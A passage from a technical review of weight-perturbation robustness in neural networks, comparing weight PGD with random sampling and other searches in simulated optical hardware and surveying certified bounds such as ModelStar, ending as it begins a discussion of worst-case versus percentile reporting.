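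Several remedies already exist for image attacks. Auto-PGD, part of AutoAttack, starts with large steps. When progress slows, it halves them and returns to the best point found so far. Andriushchenko and colleagues have used it on weights. Another remedy, momentum, adds a fraction of earlier gradients to the current one. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, this can steady the direction of an attack and make it more effective. Stutz and colleagues used momentum for bit flips and also rescaled the gradient in each layer, so that layers with large gradients did not take all the flips.

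The attack should also measure accuracy as it runs and keep the most damaging perturbation, which need not be the last. This is especially important with cross-entropy, because the loss can keep rising while accuracy goes back up. In the three-class case, an attack that moved from B to A would almost triple the loss and raise accuracy from 0% to 33%.

### Rounded weights

Networks for memory chips usually have rounded weights, and an attack can fail if it rounds them again after adding the perturbation. In the 4-bit networks of Yan and colleagues, a change of 0.03 of the range is less than half the gap between neighbouring values, so rounding again would undo every change and the attack would show no damage. In analog memory, the errors occur after rounding, so the perturbed weights should go into the network unrounded.

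Digital memory stores rounded values. With 8 bits, adjacent values are about 0.004 of the range apart, so a step of 0.001 disappears if the attack rounds after every step. Stutz and colleagues avoid this by keeping an unrounded copy of the weights. They add each step to the copy and use the rounded version only to compute the loss and its gradient. After two steps of 0.001, the copy is more than halfway to the next stored value, and the rounded weight changes.

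LeNet and ConvNet also round the inputs to each layer to 4 bits. Rounding makes the output jump between fixed values and stay flat in between, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. Software usually substitutes the gradient the network would have without rounding, which may point in the wrong direction. Yan and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. An inaccurate gradient would affect LWC and F-LWC as well as weight PGD, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them, but it could make all three underestimate the damage. A search that doesn't use gradients could help check this.

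### Networks trained against the same attack

Training a network against an attack can make the network robust, or it can make the attack worse at finding damage. For example, training might flatten the loss along the path the attack usually takes and leave damaging perturbations elsewhere. Testing the network with the same attack would produce a high robustness score in both cases.

Yan and colleagues trained networks against perturbations found by LWC, then used LWC again to measure worst-case accuracy. This training raised LeNet's accuracy at the usual bound from 7.35% to 98.26%, while training with random noise raised it only to 18.58%. The gap between the two kinds of training was much smaller on ConvNet, which scored 67.09% after training against LWC and 63.71% after training with random noise, and it was just 2 points on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues attribute the LeNet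 result to the network's simplicity. They may be right, but such a large improvement on only one network needs a test with a different attack, which they do not report. Tsai and colleagues found that training against weight PGD did not help their MNIST network, so there is no consistent pattern.

Roy and colleagues handled this better. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of random devices and devices found by two signed-gradient steps, then attacked the models with three searches not used in training. One tried random corners of the allowed box, another changed one setting at a time between its extremes, and the third, CMA-ES, repeatedly sampled around the most damaging settings found so far.

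The fine-tuned models had the lowest error under these new attacks for all four tasks and all five random seeds. In the task of predicting fluid pressure in a porous material, their largest error under the new attacks averaged 4.02%, compared with 4.84% for models fine-tuned only on random devices. The improvement was therefore not specific to the attack used in training. The result covers only 32 settings, and a network with millions of weights has many more places where an attack could miss damage.

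### Different images for searching and scoring

A perturbation that does the most damage on one set of images may do less on another. The F-LWC listing searches on training images, but worst-case accuracy usually refers to a test set. To estimate it, the attack should search on that same test set, even though this would be improper when training a network. A search on other images still gives a valid upper limit on worst-case accuracy, but it can miss perturbations that are especially damaging on the test images.

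Estimating a device's error on future inputs requires examples that were not used to choose the device. Roy and colleagues chose each device on 64 examples and measured its error on the rest, but they let random sampling choose its worst device on the measurement examples, which gave sampling an advantage. In 3 of their 120 models, a device that they had found but not selected had a larger error on the measurement examples than the selected one, so the choice of examples made a small difference.

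Computing gradients on training images instead of test images probably makes a small difference for weights too. Sun and colleagues did this and still greatly reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. The choice of images is therefore unlikely to explain why weight PGD stopped at 10.00% when another search reached 0.00%.

### What a weight PGD baseline should report

Some checks are possible because the right answer is known in advance. For a single image, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* derives the exact smallest change that flips the label in simple networks. With a limit on each weight, the smallest change to the last layer alone follows from the formula for the gap between two scores. If the network's margin is m, an attack on that layer can flip the answer once ε exceeds

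$$\frac{m}{2\sum_j |z_j|}.$$

With a margin of 1.0 and outputs z that add up to 20, this is 0.025. An attack that fails on that image at ε = 0.03 has a bug or a badly chosen step size.

Another check is to run the attack with a very large bound ε. Once ε is at least as large as every weight in the last layer, some allowed perturbation makes the network give the same answer for every input, so an attack that leaves accuracy above the share of the most common class has failed. Accuracy under attack should also never rise as ε increases.

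A paper that uses weight PGD to estimate worst-case accuracy, or as a baseline for a new search, should report at least the following:

- The value of ε and its units, which weights could change, and whether rounding happens before or after the perturbation. The paper should also give the largest change in the perturbation that it found.
- The results with cross-entropy and with a margin loss, with the share of images that received each answer. These shares would show at once whether the network had collapsed to a single answer.
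- The number of starting points and how the experimenter chose them, with the lowest accuracy and the spread between runs. Ten random starts plus the trained weights would be a reasonable minimum for small networks.
- The step size, any schedule or momentum, and the number of steps. A run with twice as many steps should show whether accuracy was still falling.
- Which images the attack used to compute gradients, choose the perturbation and measure accuracy, and whether all the images shared one perturbation.
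- Accuracy over a range of ε, including a bound large enough to guarantee a collapse.
- The result of at least one different kind of search, especially if the network was trained against weight PGD.
- The total number of forward and backward passes, including those spent on tuning. A new method and the baseline should get similar budgets for both.

Publishing the perturbation itself would help most, because anyone could then add it to the weights, check that it stays within the bound and measure the accuracy.

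## Search and sampling at equal budgets in simulated optical hardware

Yan and colleagues gave random sampling far more computing time than weight PGD and published few of the attack's settings. Roy and colleagues ran a better controlled comparison in October 2026, on simulated optical hardware. They tried several searches alongside PGD, counted the evaluations each one used, and gave random sampling as many evaluations as all the searches together. Uniform sampling still missed the most damaging case in all 24 models compared this way. But they varied 32 physical settings instead of individual weights, so their ranking of the searches may not hold for weight PGD.

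### The simulated processor

The models are neural operators, networks that predict the solution of a physical equation, such as the pressure throughout a porous material. Each of the four main layers splits a field into spatial frequencies, multiplies each frequency by a learned weight and converts the result back into a field. Two lenses can split and recombine the field, and a mask between them can apply the weights by dimming and delaying the light. Roy and colleagues simulated such a processor but did not build one.

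Eight settings describe how each layer's optics differ from the design. Two are sideways shifts of the mask, by up to 0.3 pixels. Three cover focus and tilt, and one is the phase of a reference beam. The last two are crosstalk, which is blurring between neighbouring mask pixels, and the extinction ratio, which limits how dark a pixel can be.

Each setting changes many weights at once. The four layers each have 576 masks, one for each pair of input and output channels. Each mask has 625 pixels, and each pixel has an amplitude and a phase, for a total of 2.88 million numbers across the layers. A sideways shift changes a whole mask in a fixed pattern, so the 32 settings can produce only a tiny part of the perturbations available to weight PGD.

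Every pixel also has a small random error. For the main comparison, Roy and colleagues gave every device the same draw of these errors, so the devices differed only in the 32 settings.

### 120 models and five searches

The four tasks were to predict the pressure in a porous material, the swirling of a fluid, the flow in a cavity with a moving lid, and the flow in a heat exchanger. Six training methods and five random seeds for each task gave 120 models. Twenty models trained with the 32 settings at their nominal values and only the pixel errors varying, while the other 100 trained on devices with random settings. A model's error is the overall size of the mistake in its predicted field divided by the overall size of the true field, averaged over examples.

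The five searches together used 16,256 evaluations for each model. An evaluation measures the error of one device on 64 examples.

| Search | How it works | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Random corners | Puts every setting at one end of its range, chosen at random | 200 |
| Coordinate ascent | Starts from the most damaging corner and flips one setting at a time to its other end, keeping changes that raise the error | 1,024 |
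| Differential evolution | Keeps a population of 256 devices and makes new ones by adding differences between existing ones | 3 runs of 3,328 |
| CMA-ES | Samples around the most damaging settings so far and adapts the shape of the distribution it samples from | 4 runs of 1,200 |
| PGD | Takes 30 signed-gradient steps, clipped to the allowed set | 8 runs of 31 |

With every range rescaled to [−1, 1], PGD took 15 steps of 0.25 and then 15 of 0.08. Together, the 15 longer steps are enough to cross the whole range. Four of the eight runs started from the best results of other methods, three from random points, and one near the centre.

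The searched device is the one with the highest error on the 64 examples in any of the five searches. Its reported error comes from the remaining 109 to 431 examples, depending on the task. Roy and colleagues fixed this protocol before the main experiments.

### Results with 1,000 and 16,256 random devices

In every model, the device found by search had a larger error than any of 1,000 random devices. Each ratio below is the error found by search divided by the error found by sampling.

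| Sampling method | Models | Range of the ratio | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 uniform random devices | 120 | 1.08–3.10 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 uniform random devices | 120 | 1.06–2.71 | 1.63 |
| 16,256 uniform random devices | 24 | 1.21–2.26 | 1.53 |
| 16,256 evenly spread (Sobol') points | 24 | 1.19–2.16 | 1.50 |
| 16,256 random corners | 24 | 1.00–1.90 | 1.16 |

The smallest ratio is higher with 16,256 uniform devices than with 1,000 for two reasons. The 24 models exclude the one with the smallest gap, and the equal-budget test removed the advantage sampling had when its device was chosen on the examples used for scoring.

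The size of the errors matters as well as the ratios. In the model with the smallest gap, the searched error was 0.541% and the worst of 200 random devices had 0.500%, a difference that would rarely matter. In one heat-exchanger model, the error was 0.35% for the nominal device, 0.51% for the worst of 1,000 random devices, and 1.21% for the searched device. The searched error was more than twice the nominal error in 72 of the 100 models trained on random devices, while at least one random device exceeded that threshold in 3.

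More sampling helped very little. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 16,256 uniform devices multiplied the chosen device's error by 0.97 to 1.14. For one model per task, Roy and colleagues extended the sample to 100,000 devices, and the worst of these reached only 47% to 68% of the error found by search on the 64 examples.

Random corners did much better than uniform sampling and came within 10% of the error found by search in 8 of the 24 models. The linear model of random errors predicts such an advantage. With 32 equally important settings, the best of 16,256 uniform devices should reach about 40% of the worst possible increase in error, while the best of 16,256 corners should reach about two thirds. But corners did much worse on four of the six heat-exchanger models, where search found errors 1.52 to 1.90 times as high as the corners did.

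### Where PGD worked and where it did not

Among the strong searches, PGD needed the least computation for models trained on random devices. On three of the four tasks, the single run from near the centre reached on average 97% to 100% of the highest error that any method found. Its 30 gradients took about as much computation as evaluating 90 random devices. After 1,200 evaluations, CMA-ES had reached 73% to 90% of the highest error and was still improving.

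In the cavity task, unlike the others, the run that started near the centre produced the searched device for only 4 of the 25 models trained on random devices. For 17 of them, the searched device came from a PGD run that started from another method's best result.

PGD also did worse on the 20 models trained at the nominal settings. Coordinate ascent found the searched device for 13 of them. PGD found it for the other seven, but only in runs that started from a result of coordinate ascent or differential evolution.

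A likely reason is that the worst devices for these models lie at or near corners, since random corners came within 3% of the error found by search. PGD can reach a corner, but it stops at the first one where every small step back lowers the error. Coordinate ascent moves a setting across its whole range in one jump, so it can cross a dip in the error. In the classifier with two weights, one such jump from the corner where PGD got stuck would have caused a misclassification. Roy and colleagues did not test this explanation.

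These 20 models are the closest match to the networks that weight PGD usually attacks, which are also trained without perturbing the weights. The attack then starts from the trained weights, where the loss is already small. On these 20 models, the run from near the centre was never the best search, which is therefore a bad sign for weight PGD.

Differential evolution used 61% of the evaluations and never found the searched device without help from PGD. It did better in the study it came from, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026), where it changed fewer than 1% of the inputs to digital neural operators and raised their error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. It also beat PGD there on networks whose gradients were a poor guide, while random changes of the same size almost never succeeded. The best search method can evidently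 differ between networks, which is a good reason to run more than one.

### The off-centre start and the linear estimate

The simulator shifts a mask by blending neighbouring pixels, which makes the gradient for the eight shift settings zero at the exact centre. PGD starting there would never move them. In a pilot, the searched devices had no shift at all, partly because of this zero gradient. For the main experiments, Roy and colleagues moved every setting off centre by a random amount of up to 5% of its tolerance.

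Even from the new start, PGD often ended with shifts close to zero. In six models examined on three tasks, the worst device had almost perfectly aligned masks, the sharpest crosstalk and the lowest extinction ratio. The near-zero shifts are probably not an artefact, because fixed-size signed steps would have moved the shifts away from zero if that had steadily raised the error. A worst case near zero shift would also explain why random corners did badly on the heat exchanger, since at a corner every shift is at the end of its range.

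Surprisingly, these models do worse on sharper, better aligned devices. They may have adapted to the blur in the random devices used for training, but no experiment separates the effect of sharpness from that of alignment. Testing only the most degraded optics would have missed these devices.

Roy and colleagues made a linear estimate of the error by moving each setting by 5% of its tolerance in both directions. For each setting, they multiplied the larger rise in error by 20 to cover the full tolerance, then added up the results. The estimate was unreliable, ranging from 0.27 to 1.79 times the error found by search.

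Curvature can make the estimate too low or too high. If the error grows with the square of a setting, moving the setting 5% of the way produces 0.25% of the full increase, and multiplying by 20 predicts only 5% of it. If the error rises steeply at first and then levels off, the estimate is too high. Adding up the separate effects of the settings also ignores any interaction between them. A one-step gradient attack uses the same extrapolation to choose its direction, but it measures the error at the point it reaches.

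### Searching on one error and reporting another

Weight PGD raises the loss, but accuracy is what matters. Similarly, in the heat-exchanger task, the main search maximised the average error over the pressure and velocity fields, but an engineer may need a single number, such as the mean pressure over a cross-section. Positive and negative errors cancel in a mean, so a device with a large field error can still give nearly the right mean pressure.

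In 6 of 30 models, the searched device had a smaller error in mean pressure than the worst of 1,000 random devices. In one model, the searched device's field error was 2.4 times the highest among the random devices, but 297 of the random devices had at least as large an error in mean pressure.

Roy and colleagues then used 7,000 evaluations to search directly for the largest error in mean pressure. In the same model, this search found an error of 0.87%, more than five times that of the device from the original search and 2.45 times the largest error among the random devices. Direct searches on mean pressure and on a measure of flow speed both beat all 1,000 random devices in each of the 39 models they tried.

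The direct search also found failures that random testing missed. In 11 models, none of the 1,000 random devices had an error in mean pressure above 1%, but the search found one that did, with errors ranging from 1.01% to 1.76% across the models. The count of 11 depends on the 1% threshold, which Roy and colleagues chose for illustration before they ran the search.

On the cavity task, a constant pressure offset made up 48% to 94% of the searched device's squared pressure error. This offset has no physical meaning, because only pressure differences matter in a closed cavity. With the offset removed, the searched device's error still exceeded that of the worst of 200 random devices in all 30 cavity models, by a factor of 1.07 to 2.15. In one model, it was slightly below that of the worst of 1,000 random devices. A new search using the corrected error found larger gaps in all six models tested,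 so the earlier gaps were smaller partly because the original search had used the uncorrected error.

### Fresh random errors and assumed tolerances

The main comparison used one fixed draw of the pixel errors, but a real device would have a different one. In a second test, Roy and colleagues tested the searched settings on 20 new draws and compared their average error with that of the worst of 200 random devices, each with its own draw. This simulation also included detector noise and rounding in the input and output converters. The average error of the searched settings was at least as high as that of the worst random device in 116 of the 120 models.

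The four exceptions were cavity models that Roy and colleagues had fine-tuned on a mixture of random and searched devices. Their ratios ranged from 0.67 to just below 1. In these models the pixel errors mattered about as much as the 32 settings, and the search had fitted the settings to one draw of those errors. A search over eight draws at once fell short in the same four models.

This test puts the search at a disadvantage because it compares the searched settings' average error with the random devices' maximum. In all four exceptions, the searched settings' highest error over the 20 draws was above the highest among the 200 random devices. In one, the searched settings averaged 1.04% and reached 1.66%, while the random maximum was 1.31%. The worst-case gap had therefore not vanished, but an engineer could no longer say that these settings were worse than the random devices regardless of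 the pixel errors.

A more basic weakness is that Roy and colleagues chose representative tolerances instead of using measurements from a particular platform, and sampled errors uniformly, which does not describe how manufacturing errors arise. The gap between the error found by search and the average error from random sampling depends on these choices. When they widened all the tolerances from a quarter of the standard values to twice the standard values, the error found by search rose by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1, while the average random error rose by a factor of at most 1.75. An engineer who looked only at the average might accept tolerances that are much too loose.

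The gap between search and random sampling persisted in tests of a more detailed mask model on two tasks. With retrained models, the error found by search was 1.25 to 2.42 times the largest error among 200 random devices. Nobody has yet tried the comparison on a physical processor.

### What carries over to individual weights

A pilot experiment by Roy and colleagues came much closer to weight PGD. A gradient search could change the errors of every mask pixel separately, which gave it all 2.88 million variables. Twenty random draws from the same range raised the model's error from 2.01% to at most 2.10%, while the search raised it to 48.9%, an increase about 500 times as large. The pilot used an early simulator with two known defects, and 20 draws is a small sample. Even so, the gap was much wider than with 32 settings, as one would expect if sampling becomes less effective as the number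 of independent errors grows.

Roy and colleagues do not consider a coordinated change to millions of pixels a physical tolerance, and suggest describing such errors statistically. The same objection applies to weight PGD on analog memory, where nothing coordinates the errors of separate devices.

The alternatives to PGD become impractical with many weights. Trying to flip each of 32 settings once takes 32 evaluations, but doing the same for the 11 million weights of ResNet-18 would take more than a year at the speed of the random draws by Yan and colleagues. CMA-ES keeps a matrix with an entry for every pair of settings, or 1,024 entries for 32 settings and about 121 trillion for 11 million weights. Sampling random corners still takes little compute, but the results fall far short of the linear worst case. Computing a gradient still takes only about as much compute as two extra forward passes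 per step. The other searches could still check weight PGD within a small family of perturbations, such as one scale factor per layer.

PGD's good results in the optical study may not carry over to image classifiers either. PGD maximised the same error that Roy and colleagues reported, but weight PGD cannot directly minimise a classifier's accuracy. The optical models also predict continuous fields, so the search could not stall by making a network give every image the same answer.

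### Rules for a fair comparison

Research on image attacks already has useful rules for comparing searches. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that results could vary greatly between implementations of the same attack. It counts every forward and backward pass instead of iterations, because one iteration can include restarts or internal tuning. Every attack stops at the same total number of passes, and the benchmark keeps the best result found by then.

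Roy and colleagues counted evaluations instead of passes, which slightly favoured search. Their count left out PGD's 240 gradients, which add the equivalent of about 480 evaluations, or 3% of the budget. It also left out the 1,000 random devices that supplied one of PGD's starting points. These omissions are too small to explain search's lead of at least 21% over uniform sampling, given how slowly sampling improved. They could matter in the comparison with corners, which nearly matched search in several models.

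The computation used to find a starting point should also count toward the budget. A PGD run that starts from the best device found by differential evolution depends on 9,984 earlier evaluations, so only the four independent runs show how well PGD performs by itself. The same applies to a weight PGD run that starts from the result of LWC.

Comparisons should also use the strongest form of sampling that takes little compute. In the optical study, the median gap at equal budgets was 53% with uniform sampling alone, but adding random corners reduced it to 16%. For weights, this means including samples that move every weight by exactly ε.

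To compare attacks over a range of perturbation bounds, Cinà and colleagues plot accuracy against ε and measure the area under the curve. They then compare each attack with the best result from all the attacks combined:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_0\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area for this attack}}{A_0\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area for the best combined result}}$$

Here A₀ is the accuracy before the attack and ε₀ is the smallest bound at which the combined result reaches zero accuracy. An attack scores 0 if it does no damage and 1 if it matches the best result at every bound. For example, if A₀ is 90% and the areas are 0.6ε₀ for the attack and 0.3ε₀ for the best result, the attack scores 0.5.

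The score must be adapted for weight attacks. Cinà and colleagues combine attacks by taking the best perturbation for each image, but a chip has only one set of weights, so the combined result should be the lowest accuracy on the whole dataset that any single perturbation produced at each ε. A score of 1 would still not prove that the attack had found the worst case, since every method in the comparison might have missed it.

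Comparisons of training methods also need equal budgets. Fine-tuning on a mixture of random devices and devices found by search lowered the error found by search by 13% to 44% on average, depending on the task, compared with fine-tuning on random devices alone, but it needed about twice as many forward and backward passes. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the improvement. Roy and colleagues also fine-tuned with sharpness-aware minimization, which needed about as many passes as the mixture, and it raised the error found by search on two tasks and clearly lowered it on only one. The benefit may depend on the small number of settings or on mixing in random devices, since Tsai and colleagues got no robust models from training directly against weight PGD.

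## Certified limits on the damage

A certified bound limits how much damage the searches could have missed. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes how proofs and attacks work together for input perturbations: the true robust accuracy lies between the share of images that a proof covers and the share that survive an attack. With weights, there is one more quantity in between:

$$\text{certified share} \;\le\; \text{per-example accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

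Suppose a method certifies 70 of 100 images, and weight PGD finds a perturbation under which the network still classifies 90 of the 100 correctly. Worst-case accuracy is then between 70% and 90%. This range might be narrowed by a better attack, which would lower the upper bound, or a better proof, which would raise the lower bound.

### When only the last layer changes

The simplest certificate uses the last-layer limit from Tsai and colleagues. If only that layer changes, and z denotes the outputs feeding it, the gap between the correct class c and another class i changes by

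$$\Big|\sum_j (\Delta W_{cj} - \Delta W_{ij})\, z_j\Big| \;\le\; 2\varepsilon \sum_j |z_j|,$$

because each of the two weight changes is at most ε in size.

Suppose the last layer's inputs are 3, 0, 5 and 2, which add up to 10. With ε = 0.03, no gap can change by more than 0.6. The cat picture with a margin of 1.0 keeps a margin of at least 0.4, so the network must still classify it as a cat. With ε = 0.06, the limit is 1.2, which exceeds the margin, so the bound no longer guarantees that classification.

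In this case, the failure means that the image is actually vulnerable. The bound is exact for a single image because the last-layer change that forces a single answer moves the gap by exactly the limit.

### Why separate proofs can overstate the damage

Even exact certificates for each image can overstate the damage to a whole dataset, because different images may need different weight perturbations to be misclassified. In the two-weight classifier, neither example can be certified at ε = 0.4, although worst-case accuracy at that ε is 50%.

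Adding the two scores proved that no shared perturbation could break both examples, but the certification methods for classifiers described below treat each image separately. The share of images they certify is still a valid lower limit on worst-case accuracy, but it may underestimate the worst-case accuracy of a single chip.

### Why the bound grows with depth

For a change to an earlier layer N of a network with L layers, Tsai and colleagues follow the largest possible error forward. Each unit in layer N shifts by at most ε times the sum of its inputs' absolute values. A ReLU cannot enlarge a shift. Each later layer can multiply it by at most R, the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit in that layer. The gap between classes c and i therefore changes by at most

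$$\varepsilon \sum_j |z_j| \;\times\; R_{N+1} \cdots R_{L-1} \;\times\; \sum_k |W_{ck} - W_{ik}|,$$

where z now denotes the inputs to layer N and W the weights of the last layer.

If ε is 0.001 and the inputs add up to 10, each unit shifts by at most 0.01. A unit with 100 incoming weights of average size 0.08 has R = 8, so two such layers raise the limit on each unit's shift to 0.64. If the last-layer differences add up to 6, the gap could then change by up to 3.84. With five layers instead of two, the limit on the gap's change would be almost 2,000. The same ε applied to a last layer with the same inputs gives a limit of 0.02.

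Most of this growth reflects the bounding method more than the network, because the bound assumes that every unit shifts by the maximum and that positive and negative contributions never cancel. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* calls these bounds "far less precise" than its own for similar reasons.

Tsai and colleagues argue that a three-layer network can reach the bound if, among other conditions, every row of the middle weight matrix has the same absolute sum, but equal sums aren't enough. With rows of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which both have an absolute sum of 2, no shift of the two units below produces the maximum change in both rows at once. If the two rows count equally towards the gap, the true maximum is half the bound.

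A more serious problem is that Tsai and colleagues' theorem for changes to several layers can give a limit that is too low. The theorem uses the largest total output that each layer can produce, which they calculate by raising every weight by ε (or, in the first layer, moving it by ε in the direction of its input's sign). But raising a unit's output can lower the next layer's output if the weight between them is negative.

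In a small counterexample, an input of 1 feeds two units through weights of 1. A third unit receives their outputs through weights of 10 and −10, and feeds two classes through weights of 1. With ε = 0.1 everywhere, the theorem limits the change in the gap between the classes to 0.044. But if the weights into the first two units become 1.1 and 0.9, and those into the third become 10.1 and −9.9, the third unit outputs 2.2. Class weights of 1.1 and 0.9 then widen the gap from 0 to 0.44, ten times the theorem's limit.

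Letting each unit's output move in either direction when calculating the next layer's range fixes the problem, but generally makes the bound looser. The single-layer results are unaffected, and the penalty that Tsai and colleagues built from the theorem can still help in training, which doesn't require a proven bound.

Convolutional layers loosen the bound further. Tsai and colleagues write a convolution as a large matrix and let every entry change, although the same stored weight appears in many entries and most of the other entries are fixed at zero. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a fault corrupts a stored parameter and therefore affects every place in the network that uses it. A bound that treats those places as independent covers many perturbations that this kind of fault cannot cause.

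### Linear bounds on each unit

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, had already developed a tighter method by adapting one for input perturbations. It keeps track of the signs of the weights. For each unit, it first works out the range of values that can enter the ReLU, then encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If the value y lies between −1 and 3, for example, then

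$$0.75\,y \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; 0.75\,(y+1).$$

Substituting these lines layer by layer gives linear lower and upper limits on every class score, as functions of the perturbed weights. Contributions that reach a score along different paths can now cancel before the method takes absolute values. The network passes the check if the minimum of the correct class's lower limit exceeds the maximum of every other class's upper limit. This takes little compute because the extremes of a linear function over the allowed set have a simple formula. Weng and colleagues repeat the check in a binary search for the largest ε that they can certify.

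The comparison is still conservative. When the perturbation is in an early layer, the method compares the lowest cat score with the highest dog score, even though the change that minimises the cat score may also lower the dog score. Changes in two layers are even harder to bound because their effects multiply, so Weng and colleagues fall back on separate ranges for each unit.

### ModelStar

*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the information about how the scores move together. It represents a layer's possible outputs as a star set, which is a central point plus a combination of fixed directions whose coefficients obey linear constraints. When only one layer is perturbed, its output for a given image is linear in the weight changes, so the star set describes the possible outputs exactly before the ReLU.

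In a fully connected layer, each weight affects only one unit, so all the errors feeding a unit combine into a single range without loss. A layer with 65,536 weights and 256 units therefore needs only 256 directions. ModelStar then passes the set through the remaining layers, enlarging it slightly where a ReLU would bend it, and checks whether any point in the final set gives a wrong class at least as high a score as the correct one. If none does, the image is certified.

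When a second layer also changes, its errors multiply those already in the set, so the result is no longer linear. ModelStar encloses these products in a box, which gives a valid but looser bound.

Zubair and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST classifier with five hidden layers of 1024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 units. They state ε as a percentage of the range between the layer's smallest and largest weights. The tutorial *Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)*, from the developers of the NNV verification tool, gives these results for 100 images with one layer perturbed at a time:

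| Perturbed layer | ε, % of weight range | Certified by ModelStar | Certified by Weng and colleagues' method | Certified by Tsai and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.1 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 69 | 13 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0.1 | 100 | 99 | 89 |
| Fifth | 0.2 | 92 | 41 | 12 |
| Last (sixth) | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Last (sixth) | 1.0 | 83 | 83 | 83 |

All three methods agree on the last layer because even the simplest bound is exact there. At 1%, each of the 17 uncertified images therefore has some allowed perturbation that breaks it, possibly a different one for each image. Worst-case accuracy on the full set of 100 images is between 83% and 99%, and only a search with a shared perturbation can show how many of the 17 fail together.

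Two layers earlier, at 0.2%, the bound from Tsai and colleagues certifies none of the images, while ModelStar certifies 69. The other 31 may or may not be robust, because ModelStar's final set can include outputs that no perturbation produces. Running weight PGD on that layer alone, with the same images and ε, would take little compute and could narrow the range of how many images are robust.

The differences are just as large for the first layer, which has 802,816 weights. With a perturbation of 0.03%, ModelStar certified 189 of 200 images, while the method from Weng and colleagues certified 52. When the third and fourth layers were perturbed together, ModelStar certified all 200 images at some perturbation sizes where the older method certified none. Zubair and colleagues had to write their own version of the older method because its published repository did not contain the code, so some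 of the gap could come from their implementation. They left the method from Tsai and colleagues out of the two-layer test because they thought it had no bound for that case, overlooking the theorem with the error.

For a convolutional MNIST network, ModelStar certified all 20 test images with the first convolutional layer perturbed by 0.5% or the second by 0.2%. For the next three layers, the largest perturbations at which it certified all 20 were about 0.05%, 0.04% and 0.03%. Zubair and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a shortcut that reduces the number of directions from one per weight to one per unit. This shortcut is exact for fully connected layers but not for convolutions, where each weight affects many units. So the lower figures are poor evidence that those layers are more fragile.

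### How far certificates are from hardware tolerances

Rounding a weight to 8 bits causes an error of at most about 0.2%, so these certificates are already useful for checking compression one layer at a time. They are much less useful for analog memory. In the hardware studies by Yan and colleagues, every layer can change by 3%, which is 15 times the 0.2% in the table and 100 times the 0.03% tested on the first layer. ModelStar can handle several perturbed layers, but the set becomes looser and the computation slower with each added layer.

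Even better proofs could not certify most of the networks in those studies as robust. Gradient search reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.00%, so no certificate is needed to establish its worst case. A certificate would be most valuable where an attack does little damage, as with the LeNet that kept 98.26% accuracy after training against the same search used to test it. Even a modest certified share would help show whether the network had become robust or the search had stopped working.

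Few verification tools attempt to handle weight perturbations. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of a tool that now includes ModelStar, and it is the only tool in the paper's comparison that supports them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also lists this support among the tool's features. The support does not yet extend to attention layers, so it cannot be used on transformers. *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks* (Bondalakunta and Prabhakar) uses a related set representation for networks whose weights and biases are ranges instead of single numbers.

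Digital faults need a different proof, because flipping a stored bit makes a weight jump to another value. ModelStar covers continuous changes, so it could include a bit flip only by also allowing every value between the original weight and the flipped one. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a verifier for bit flips.

### A certificate for the optical processor

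Roy and colleagues tried to certify two of their models for pressure in a porous material, which have 32 physical settings rather than thousands of weights. They used ten test inputs for each model. They approximated each layer's response to its settings by a second-order polynomial, bounded the remaining error, and carried the result through the network. They also searched for the most damaging settings for each input, so the certified bound and the damage found by the search are both per-example averages.

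| Share of the full tolerance | Certified error divided by the highest error found |
|---|---|
| up to 0.005 | 1.01–1.09 |
| 0.01 | 2.03–2.46 |
| 0.03 | 127–160 |
| 0.1 | about 4,900–6,100 |
| 1 | 6 × 10⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁸ |

At the full tolerance, search found an error of 6.7% in one model, while the certified upper bound was about four billion percent. The true worst case could be close to the search result or far above it, and the bound is too loose to help determine which.

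The close agreement at small tolerances is also less impressive than it looks, because the settings barely affect the error there. At 0.005 of the tolerance, the same model's error was about 2.40% before the search. The search raised it to 2.41%, and the certificate allowed 2.58%. The certificate therefore allowed an increase more than ten times as large as the one the search found, so either the certificate was too cautious or the search missed most of the possible damage.

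The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. When Roy and colleagues allowed for a small rounding error in each entry of the optical masks, the ratio was already 1.72 to 2.02 at a thousandth of the tolerance. None of the random devices they checked exceeded the bound, which is some evidence that the code is correct but doesn't replace the missing rounding analysis.

Roy and colleagues could not tell how much of the growth came from the processor's real behaviour and how much from the method. One remedy would be to divide the allowed set into smaller boxes and certify each one, but covering the full tolerance with boxes of 0.005 would take 200³², or more than 10⁷³, boxes. Splitting only the few most important settings would take less computation, but Roy and colleagues concluded that it would not have helped, because in an earlier version of the simulator the curvature was spread over many settings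 and across layers.

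## Reporting the worst case or a low percentile

Even if engineers knew the exact worst-case accuracy, they would still have to decide whether to worry about a perturbation that would almost never occur by chance. The researchers who posed the worst-case problem for analog memory have taken both positions, in two 2023 papers that share three authors. In October, Yan and colleagues called worst-case analysis "impractical" for judging an accelerator and proposed a low percentile of accuracy instead. In December, Yan and colleagues wrote that safety-critical uses require considering the worst case "irrespective of its probability".

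### The argument for the worst case

The argument in the 2022 and December 2023 papers runs roughly as follows:

1. In medical devices, flight control and nuclear systems, some failures are intolerable however unlikely they are.
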